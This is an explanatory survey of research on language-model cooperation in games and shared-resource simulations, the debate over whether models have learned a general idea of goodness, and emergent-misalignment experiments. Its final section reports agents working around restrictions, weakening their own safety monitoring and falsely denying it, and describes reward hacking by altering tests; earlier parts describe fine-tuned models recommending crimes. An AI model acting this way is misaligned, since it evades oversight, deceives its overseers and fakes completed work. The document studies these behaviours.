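By 2026, the gap that Li and Shirado found in one-round games had closed, because models without reasoning had become uncooperative too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, and the recent ones consistently defected with or without reasoning. The study gave the models selfish goals, so they were partly following instructions when they defected. The same models often cooperated when it was in their interest, for example when they could sign contracts that compensated the cooperator or let a mediator with a published plan decide for them.

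The best evidence comes from testing the same model with and without reasoning. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through ten cooperation games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, at 36.6% compared with 31.0%. These differences are small compared with the range across all 25 models, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

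A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. From one generation to the next, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. Greater capability alone can't explain both changes. However, differences in opponents may explain some of the gap between Opus and GPT-5 Nano, because Affonso had the more expensive models play only against scripted strategies, while the cheaper ones also played each other.

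Average cooperation rates can also hide how well reasoning models adapt to their partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older non-reasoning models with three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with one that tried to exploit them. *SODE*, a 2026 study of social behaviour in language models, likewise found that reasoning models distinguished more sharply between such partners than non-reasoning models did.

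In a further test, de Melo and colleagues changed the payoffs so that each player did best by cooperating, whatever the other did. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, apparently because they were still trying to match their partner. The newer models always cooperated. They understood the game better, which made them more cooperative, but an agent indifferent to its partner would benefit just as much from that understanding. De Melo and colleagues also can't attribute the improvement to reasoning alone, because the newer models were trained differently and still did better than the older ones when given less time to think.

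The last round is a better test of concern, because defecting can no longer reduce an agent's later payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator earned the agent 2 extra points and left the partner with 3 fewer, so an agent guided only by the choice rule would need a concern weight above 2/3 to cooperate. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. All three are reasoning models and understood the game.

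Affonso found a similar split. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and last round, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. He suggests that Anthropic's training may have taught its models to value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not be inclined to work backwards from the end of the game. Opus nearly always copied its partner's last move, and that habit would produce cooperation in the last round without concern for the partner.

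### What the reasoning is about

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it saw the last two rounds and in 21% when it saw the last 80. With a longer record, the models tended to focus on old defections and play cautiously. Replacing the record with an invented one full of cooperative moves restored much of the lost cooperation, so the record's length wasn't the only cause of the decline. Removing the chain of thought often reduced the decline.

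Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, including three it hadn't trained on. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate as well as to look ahead.

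Reasoning can also lead a model to cooperate in a single-round game, where cooperating can't bring gains in later rounds. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their partner's decisions were to their own, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. This fits the superrational argument from Hofstadter's letter. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If a model expects its partner to match its choice with probability *p* and otherwise defect, it scores 2*p* on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate when *p* is above one half.

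Higher reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to the results of this kind of calculation, but that doesn't show whether the calculation is right. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity because it treated its partner's decision as independent of its own. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were only random noise.

Kundu and colleagues found that the models' reasoning mostly lacked concern for the total welfare of both players. The models cooperated largely because they expected to earn more by doing so. That motive gives a model no reason to help a partner who makes decisions differently from it, as most people presumably do.

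## Do language models behave better when shown more consequences and a longer future?

Language models often look after a shared resource better when they are told what overuse will do to it. In nearly all the experiments, though, the agents who overuse the resource also suffer from it, so a model can improve without caring about anyone else. These experiments change what a model considers, whereas those in the last section mostly changed how long it reasoned.

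### Five fishermen and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery version, the copies play fishermen on a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good.

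Each agent can safely catch 10 tons a month, because the 50 tons left in the lake double back to 100. Catching 12 tons each looks only slightly greedier, but it empties the lake in the third month:

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 (they wanted 60) | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 32 tons, compared with 120 over the year at 10 tons a month. A single greedy agent can also empty the lake, but more slowly. If one takes 12 tons a month and the others keep taking 10, the lake is empty in the fifth month, and the greedy agent has caught at most 60 tons. A patient agent that cared only about its own income would therefore hold back. The instructions gave each fisherman that goal, to maximize his long-run income, and didn't ask him to cooperate.

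Piatti and colleagues also wrote two more versions with the same arithmetic, one about shepherds who share a pasture and one about factory owners who pollute a shared river. They ran each model five times in each of the three versions. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Eleven models never did, and most of them used up the resource in the first month.

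GPT-4-turbo saved the lake in all five runs, the river in one and the pasture in none. It probably understood the consequences less well in the river and pasture stories, since it has no obvious reason to favor fishermen over shepherds. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent has to track only the fish, not both sheep and grass. Models that scored higher on separate tests of the skills the game requires also survived longer. The best predictor was how often a model chose a sustainable catch when deciding alone, which accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. No model chose one more than 30% of the time.

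### What if everyone did that?

People often judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it, which moral psychologists call universalization. Piatti and colleagues tried to prompt this kind of thinking by adding one sentence to each agent's memory: if everyone fishes more than a certain number of tons, the fish population will shrink next month. They filled in the number each month, starting at 10. These are the results across all three versions of the game:

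| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months, without the sentence (of 15) | With the sentence (of 15) | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 15 | 9.3 → 12 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 12 | 6.6 → 11.5 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 | 15 | 4.5 → 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 10 | 1.0 → 8.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0 | 5 | 1.1 → 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.1 → 7.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 | 4 | 1.3 → 5.3 |
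| Qwen 72B | 0 | 3 | 1.8 → 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 1 | 1.0 → 5.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 1 | 1.0 → 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 → 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

(The tables in *Cooperate or Collapse* label the second model GPT-4, but the gains they list match only GPT-4-turbo's results without the sentence.)

This is a large effect for one sentence, but the sentence tells agents how much fish the lake can replace as well as offering a moral perspective. GPT-4o's catches suggest that the number mattered a great deal. GPT-4o already kept the fishery from collapsing every time without the sentence, and with it each agent's catch over the year rose from about 71 tons to 117. The agents had been fishing more cautiously than they needed to, and once they knew the limit they fished almost up to it. A purely moral appeal for restraint would be unlikely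 to raise catches.

Researchers could test the two parts separately. They could tell some agents that the lake can replace 50 tons a month, without mentioning what everyone does. They could ask other agents what would happen if everyone fished as those agents plan to, without giving a number. If the second group did as well as the first, the moral question would explain more of the improvement.

Even then, universalization benefits outsiders only if the agent takes their interests into account. The owner of one of the two petrol stations described earlier might ask what would happen if every station cut its prices, see that every owner would earn less, and keep the price high, leaving drivers to pay more.

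### Repeating the experiment

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery simulation with eight of the original models, running each setup three times. With the universalization sentence, survival rose from one month to 12 for GPT-3.5 and from two months to 12 for both Llama 3 models. Mistral 7B improved from one month to 6.7 on average but never lasted the year. Llama 2 7B and 13B still emptied the lake in the first month, apparently because they couldn't use the safe limit they had been given.

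GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted all 12 months either way. Among the models that Curvo and colleagues added, GPT-4o-mini rose from one month to 12, while the tiny Qwen 2.5 0.5B rose only from 1.3 to 2.3. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 1 to 7.7. (The text of the study describes this last model as doing worse with the sentence, but its tables record the improvement.)

Without the sentence, agents running DeepSeek-V3, another addition, caught 119.4 tons each out of a possible 120. But in Li and Shirado's one-round prisoner's dilemmas, DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 trials. A selfish agent that plans well would produce both results, because restraint increases its own catch over time in the fishery, while cooperating in a single round always lowers its own score.

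An explanation from another agent could work much like the researchers' sentence. When Curvo and colleagues put one copy of GPT-4o-mini among four of DeepSeek-V3, it overfished in the first month. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent pointed out that the lake would run down if everyone caught that much, and GPT-4o-mini agreed to cut its catch from 20 tons to 10. All the groups with this mix lasted the year. Groups with three copies of GPT-4o-mini and two of DeepSeek-V3 emptied the lake in the first month, before an agent could explain the problem.

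The results also depended on the kind of task. In another version of the game with the same underlying arithmetic, the agents were housemates who had to remove accumulating rubbish. Llama 2 13B lasted all 12 months in this version without any special prompt, although it had failed in the fishery even with one. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues think the models may have learned the human habit of sharing chores. If so, the model could succeed by following that habit, without looking further ahead.

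### Running out of electricity

Agents may also drain a resource despite being warned about it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model play households sharing an energy reserve. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. Each household's goal was to keep its own electricity running throughout the simulation. The prompt also included a warning that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you".

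The reserve regrows each day by

r · S · (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r sets the speed. It regrows fastest when it is half full. In the hardest of the main conditions, K was 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh), r was 0.611 and the reserve started at 30 kWh, so it gained about 9.2 kWh on the first day. After using their own stored energy, the four households needed 11 kWh from it each night. If they took it all, the reserve would fall below half, regrow more slowly and fall faster.

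The households could quite easily have kept the reserve from running out. The shortfall was about 1.8 kWh a night, so each household had to switch off a little under 0.5 kWh of its 10 kWh demand, and could switch off up to 3 kWh. Yet in 29 of 30 runs they practically emptied the reserve, on average between rounds 14 and 20 of 24. An empty reserve doesn't regrow, so the households then had to buy expensive electricity from the grid. When the reserve regrew fast enough to meet their needs, the same models kept it from running low, so they weren't just draining whatever was available.

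Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the models with calculated strategies that gave different weights to later service. In one calculation, each household considered only its own losses. In the other, a single planner chose for all four and counted their losses equally. The results for the hardest main condition were:

| Whose losses count | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the household's own | The reserve runs down | The reserve survives |
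| All four households' equally | The reserve survives | The reserve survives |

At γ = 0.95, a loss 14 rounds away counts about half as much as a loss now, and self-interested households save the reserve. At γ = 0.90, it counts less than a quarter as much, and they drain the reserve. The language models' results resembled those of self-interested households with a γ between 0.90 and 0.92.

This is a failure of foresight because the households damaged their own future supply, which they could have saved even with a concern weight of zero on everyone else. Concern might still have offset some of their impatience, since the planner who counts everyone preserves the reserve even at 0.90. But that planner also controls all four households, so no one else can take what it leaves.

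Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve renews itself, and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern, so the comparison doesn't show how the models think about time. The households couldn't communicate or see one another's withdrawals. In GovSim, preventing the agents from talking increased overuse by 22%.

The form of the information may matter too. The households knew the expected inflow and their own needs, but they would have had to multiply those needs by four and notice that the total was too high. GovSim's extra sentence gave the agents the result of that kind of calculation. All the households received the general warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helped. An obvious next step is to tell some households how much each could safely take.

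### Reminders and deadlines

*SODE* reminded models that the highest-earning strategy for a single round may not give the highest total score. The reminder added no facts about the game. *SODE* tested it on two small models, Qwen3-8B, which is a reasoning model, and Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't. The models played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners, some generous and some exploitative.

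Qwen cooperated more with generous partners than with exploitative ones, and the gap grew from 53 percentage points without the reminder to 80 with it, mainly because Qwen kept cooperating with the generous partners. Llama hardly changed. It cooperated *less* with generous partners than with exploitative ones, by 12 points without the reminder and 10 points with it.

Qwen's written reasoning shows that it had been ignoring how its choice would affect its partner's later moves. The payoffs were those of Shimo's games (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner). In one round, Qwen let p be the chance that its partner would cooperate. It calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always more. This calculation is correct for a single round, but it treats p as fixed when later rounds depend on what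 Qwen does. The most generous partner was certain to cooperate again after a round of mutual cooperation, but the chance fell to 18% if Qwen defected on it.

The reminder made Qwen better at judging when cooperation would benefit it. It mentioned only the model's own score, and Qwen still stopped cooperating with exploitative partners. Llama may have needed more than a reminder, since it hadn't been adjusting sensibly to its partners before.

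Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, shortened the future instead. They ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, told the models to maximise their total score, and gave them the chance that the match would end after each round. Against a grim-trigger partner, cooperation pays only if the chance of another round is above 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini cooperated at these rates:

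| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 75% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 25% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini cooperated when the expected future was long enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and stopped when it was too short. The modest version of the claim predicts this for an agent that cooperates out of self-interest. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase of the tournament. At the shortest horizon, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o-mini died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but the fall in Gemini's cooperation rate from 77% to 2% is unlikely to be due to chance.

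GPT-4o-mini's cooperation against its own interest is harder to explain. In one case it wrote that cooperation could build trust and lead to more cooperative rounds if the game continued. That reason is self-interested rather than kind, and it is a poor one when the game has a 75% chance of ending. The model may simply have had a strong habit of cooperating.

Mentioning the future was also associated with different choices in the two companies' models. In a sample of explanations, OpenAI's models cooperated 91% of the time when they mentioned how long the game might last and 84% when they didn't. When the chance of another round was 75%, Gemini models cooperated 63% of the time when they mentioned it and 82% when they didn't. The models chose when to mention the future, so these figures don't establish that doing so changed their choices, but they give reason to doubt that more attention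 to the future affects every model the same way.

### Help for those who can't return it

The experiments added different things to what the models considered, and an agent that cares only about itself could respond to most of them in the same way:

| What the researchers added | Example | Why an indifferent agent might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The safe catch in Piatti and colleagues' game | Its own income lasts longer |
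| Foresight | The reminder in *SODE* | Its total score rises |
| A moral frame | The idea of everyone overfishing | It also depends on the lake, and the sentence includes the safe catch |
| An instruction | The compassion prompts that Laukkonen and colleagues gave GPT-4o | It does what the prompt asks |

Instructions can also remove concern. In another GovSim experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to four established agents after three months and told it that it only wanted to make money and didn't care whether any fish remained. With GPT-4o in all the roles, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. It may have done so because restraint would earn it more or because it gave in to the group, and neither reason would mean that it had begun to care about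 the villagers.

Of these studies, *SODE* comes closest to testing concern for others, using single-round games with a stranger the model would never meet again. Reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more when they believed future partners would see their choice than when it was anonymous, and other models cooperated 4 points more. The increase reflects concern for reputation, but in a few anonymous trials with no information about the stranger, reasoning models still cooperated 60% of the time and the others 20%.

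Under those payoffs, an agent guided only by the choice rule needs a concern weight above 1/4 to cooperate with a stranger it expects to defect, and above 2/3 to cooperate with one it expects to cooperate. The models may have cooperated because their concern weights were that high, because they treated cooperation as the proper answer, or because they assumed the stranger would reason as they did. The researchers didn't vary what the models knew about the effects on the stranger, so the trials can't show whether knowing more would have made the models kinder.

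GovSim's river could provide a better test. Only the five factory owners receive payoffs in the game, and nobody downstream has anything to lose. Researchers could add a village that loses 4 units for every pallet of goods an owner makes, while the owner earns 1. The villagers would be unable to vote, join the discussions or retaliate. Some owners would learn about the village, and others would read an equally long passage about something irrelevant.

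An owner that cared only about itself would make 10 pallets a month whether or not it knew about the village, but one with a concern weight above 1/4 would make fewer once it knew. To find out whether the information created that concern or only let the model act on concern it already had, the researchers would also have to measure how the same model treated other strangers beforehand.

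## Have language models learned a general idea of goodness?

In experiments, training a language model to misbehave in one narrow task can make it misbehave in many others, which suggests that language models have learned a general idea of good and bad character. But the same experiments suggest that a model can have this idea and stop acting on it.

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, thinks language models have learned a general idea of goodness that is robust enough to make powerful AI much easier to build safely. He directs a research programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, and has changed his mind about this twice. Until 2012 he believed that a mind better than ours at every kind of thinking would also be better at morality. He lost confidence after 2016, when the program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaZero mastered Go and chess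 by playing against itself, without learning anything about right and wrong.

Dalrymple still accepts that strategic ability can exist without moral ability. But in his 2026 dialogue with Alfour, he argues that the most efficient way to get strategic ability in practice is to learn basically all human concepts, including goodness, and correct them until they fit together. He thinks that at some point between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, models came to understand goodness rather than merely copy what people value.

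### An idea that different minds would reach

Dalrymple calls goodness a natural abstraction, a phrase he learned from the researcher John Wentworth. An abstraction leaves out most details and keeps the ones that matter for many purposes. The temperature of the water in a kettle, for example, leaves out the path of each molecule, but you can use it to decide when to make tea. An abstraction is natural if minds with different starting points would arrive at it.

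Dalrymple compares goodness to integration in calculus, where the basic idea is simple but people need many seemingly unrelated tricks to apply it. He thinks aliens would probably use mostly the same ones. In another 2026 dialogue, with tutor vals, he predicts that independent minds would come to value compassion, the relief of suffering and freedom from coercion, but he doesn't expect them all to adopt "one human, one vote".

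He expects this agreement for a reason similar to Oesterheld's argument for cooperation across the universe. Minds that can never meet would favour the ways of life they expect other such minds to favour, and the largest coalition of these minds would determine what is ethical. One reader called the theory a promissory note because nobody has robustly defined this coalition or shown that its policy would be good for humans in the near term.

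Even if every mind would recognise goodness after enough reflection, Dalrymple doesn't expect every mind to get that far. He pictures goodness as the bottom of a basin. A model that has read all of human literature starts somewhere on the slope, and reflecting on its values would move it towards the bottom. He thinks it would be almost impossibly hard to get a model into the basin by training it from scratch on rewards alone. His claim is therefore about models that learn from human writing, and a superintelligence built like AlphaZero could still be a paperclip maximiser.

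He also distinguishes between a model learning what goodness is, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when someone pressures the model not to. He says models in 2026 often try to deceive their users, so they don't act on it reliably. He still puts the risk at 5–8%, which he considers unacceptable.

### Has anyone found it?

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, thinks neither people nor models have discovered a natural abstraction of goodness. In his view, human morals work tolerably well close to everyday experience but fail massively outside it. He argues that someone who had discovered goodness should be able to say which constitutions are better, or what a person with power over everyone else ought to do.

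Dalrymple tried to answer one such question, about abortion. He said abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour replied that many people see moral weight from the start, and that most babies couldn't survive without their parents either.

Disagreement about ethics doesn't prove there is nothing to discover. Dalrymple points out that physicists still can't reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, and few people conclude there are no laws of physics. But physicists on both sides of a dispute accept the results of thousands of experiments, and it is less clear what the equivalent would be in ethics.

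Alfour also finds that models give contradictory answers about what is good, depending heavily on the prompt. This could mean that a model has no settled idea of goodness, or that it has one but tells people what they want to hear instead. Dalrymple blames some of models' bad behaviour on hostile instructions from the companies that deploy them.

Dalrymple and Alfour disagree most sharply about evidence. Dalrymple regained his confidence largely by talking to models, and he thinks that people with more than 1,000 hours of practice can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour answers that anyone who practices that much with a model will pick up its associations and tastes and start to care what it would think. He adds that people who dislike its answers stop using it, so the enthusiasts who remain aren't a fair sample.

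Dalrymple accepts much of this. He says he would have avoided language models if he had wanted only to protect his own judgement, and he hopes some people will avoid them. In the comments on *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, he advises users to insist on honesty and learn to spot increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour objects that a user who stops finding deceptions may only have reached the limit of what they can detect.

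Alfour is right that these conversations can't do much to persuade anyone else. But researchers could test the skill that Dalrymple describes. They could give experienced users two hours with each of ten unfamiliar models, then ask them to predict which models will lie to finish a task. If these users predicted more accurately than people who had seen only the models' scores on standard tests, their impressions would deserve more weight.

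Alfour and Dalrymple would accept different things as progress. Alfour wants to see reliable solutions to coordination problems, a good account of how to raise children, and answers to old moral dilemmas that become common knowledge. He would also value impressions from putting models in many realistic moral situations and classifying what they did. Dalrymple thinks question-and-answer tests don't capture goodness at all. He predicts that much of the confusion about morality and its classic dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032, though the answers may not have reached everyone.

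Most of Alfour's tests are very demanding. A model could understand goodness as well as a thoughtful nurse does and still not know how to fix democracy. Passing every test also wouldn't show that a model is good because, as a commenter on the dialogue points out, it may know what goodness means and not care.

### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving people code with security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

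*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions Betley and colleagues selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they fixed in advance. In a control, the examples presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, and the misaligned answers largely disappeared. The model seems to have generalised from the apparent intent behind the code.

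Training on bad advice can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers about the same subjects had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree when trained on wrong answers, so the loss of earlier safety training can't be the whole explanation.

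Wang and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features were weaker in the misaligned models, and that strengthening some of these restored good behaviour.

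Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate many characters from human writing, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give dangerous advice about brakes. Training a model on such advice therefore makes it behave more like a villain in other ways too.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four smaller models. After training on subtly harmful advice, these models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. The web pages that activated the features most strongly included stories about villains and domination. Training on the pages themselves didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but training on invented questions and answers with the same themes did, producing misaligned answers up to about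 10% of the time. The models may have already learned to represent villains, and the new examples may attach that representation to the assistant's role.

### Why both sides can cite it

Dalrymple cites emergent misalignment as evidence for his view. A model that starts praising dictators after being trained on insecure code must in some way represent both as bad, and it may generalise just as widely about goodness. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model ethics from scratch, so it presumably still had an idea of goodness.

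His opponents can reply that the idea didn't protect the model. A few thousand coding examples were enough to change how it treated people, even though it had been trained on the same books as before. Alfour says he cares very little about this research, partly because he has retrained many models and may find the result too obvious.

Retraining can change a model's behaviour a great deal while leaving its general ability almost intact. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, retrained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. They measured each increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a model that misbehaved in 20% of answers before retraining and 60% after would score 50%, because the rate rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

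| Model | Average rise in bad behaviour (share of possible rise) | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.5% | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.6% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.0% | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.7% | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.7% | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.9% | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.1% | +0.2 |

(Ability is the average of tests in science, mathematics and following instructions.)

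Llama became much worse behaved but lost little ability. In the choice rule, its concern weights may have fallen while its predictions stayed about as good. The evidence doesn't fully match this explanation, since the eight behaviours include making up facts, and the ability tests don't measure whether a model can still tell who will get hurt. Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence. When they strengthened the feature for questionable characters, GPT-4o recommended more illegal acts but didn't make more factual errors.

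The two newest models changed least, as Dalrymple would hope. But the training method affected only part of Qwen3.8's unusual design, which may explain its near-zero score. Gemma 4's deception still rose by 42.5% of the maximum possible increase. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it changed.

They also found that retrained models can be bad in different ways. Among pairs of models that scored identically on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than a fifth of the possible rise on at least one behaviour. The models may have learned to recognise several kinds of stock villain. That is easier than learning what is good, since most people can identify the villain in a film but still disagree about moral questions such as abortion.

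Other researchers doubt that the spread of bad behaviour shows much understanding. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, attribute it to how a model stores features. Features share space inside the model, so strengthening one can also strengthen its neighbours. If harmful features lie close to the ones that the new training strengthens, bad behaviour could spread without the model treating the trained behaviour and the other bad behaviour as morally alike.

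Some of the original results are also less stable than they looked. Nadaf prevented emergent misalignment in one model by removing a group of persona features during training, which cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But when he repeated the comparison between insecure code and the security course, the course examples produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than the insecure code (1.8–5.2%). Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment, but the apparently rapid recovery mostly disappeared once they controlled for answer length. The recovery after 120 examples may therefore be weaker evidence for Dalrymple's view than it seems.

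Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, describe how later training on harmless data can partly undo what a model learned earlier, including safe behaviour. Dalrymple could answer that he expects models to improve by reflecting on their values, not through arbitrary training, but companies also train their models on many other things.

### What models say they prefer

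If models share an idea of goodness, their preferences should be consistent and reasonably humane. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were more consistent. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, scored each outcome by how strongly a model seemed to prefer it, and checked how well the scores predicted its choices. The largest models very rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models also had more similar preferences, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text.

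GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued a life in Pakistan above one in China, a life in China above one in the United States, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. A model can therefore become more coherent without becoming fairer. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, which shifted its preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

Critics question whether these were real preferences. The models had to pick one outcome, so a slight leaning could look like a firm view about whose life matters more. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that GPT-4o mostly treated lives in different countries as equal when the question allowed that answer. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o would ration medicine this way. Dalrymple could add that GPT-4o came early in the period in which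 he thinks models learned what goodness is.

*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 newer models from five companies how they would want to change themselves, which is a more relevant question. All of them rejected clearly harmful changes, such as becoming deceptive or hostile. Anthropic's models also strongly favoured changes that would make them more aligned (correlations of 0.62 to 0.72), while xAI's Grok 4.1 showed almost no such tendency (0.04). The author concludes that models become aligned because companies train them to be, not on their own.

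That seems the simplest explanation, and it fits the game experiments, in which cooperation correlated more with who developed a model than with its reasoning. All these models had read a vast amount of human writing, so reading it can't be enough to make them want to be better. Dalrymple might say that Grok has learned the idea but doesn't act on it. To support that, he would need a way to detect the idea in a model that shows no sign of wanting to follow it.

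### What agents did in 2026

The strongest models of 2026 can discuss ethics fluently, but they don't always behave well when they have a job to finish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. The same month, ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported that OpenAI's agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

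Incident reports can't show how often agents behave well, and an agent that misreads an instruction may have made a mistake, though the false denial is harder to excuse. These incidents don't refute Dalrymple, who already grants that models deceive people, but they show that what a model says about honesty is a poor guide to how it will act when it has a deadline and account access.

Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, had warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of actual help, and that they are learning to game the grading.

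For example, suppose an agent has to repair a program and gets a reward when the program passes a set of tests. It could alter the tests instead, which earns the same reward for less work if the grader doesn't detect the change. The agent may understand what the user wanted and still learn to cheat, and a better model of the grader would help it cheat without getting caught.

Wang and colleagues found early signs that such habits spread. Models they trained to cheat on real coding problems also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although these models scored zero on the main test for misalignment.

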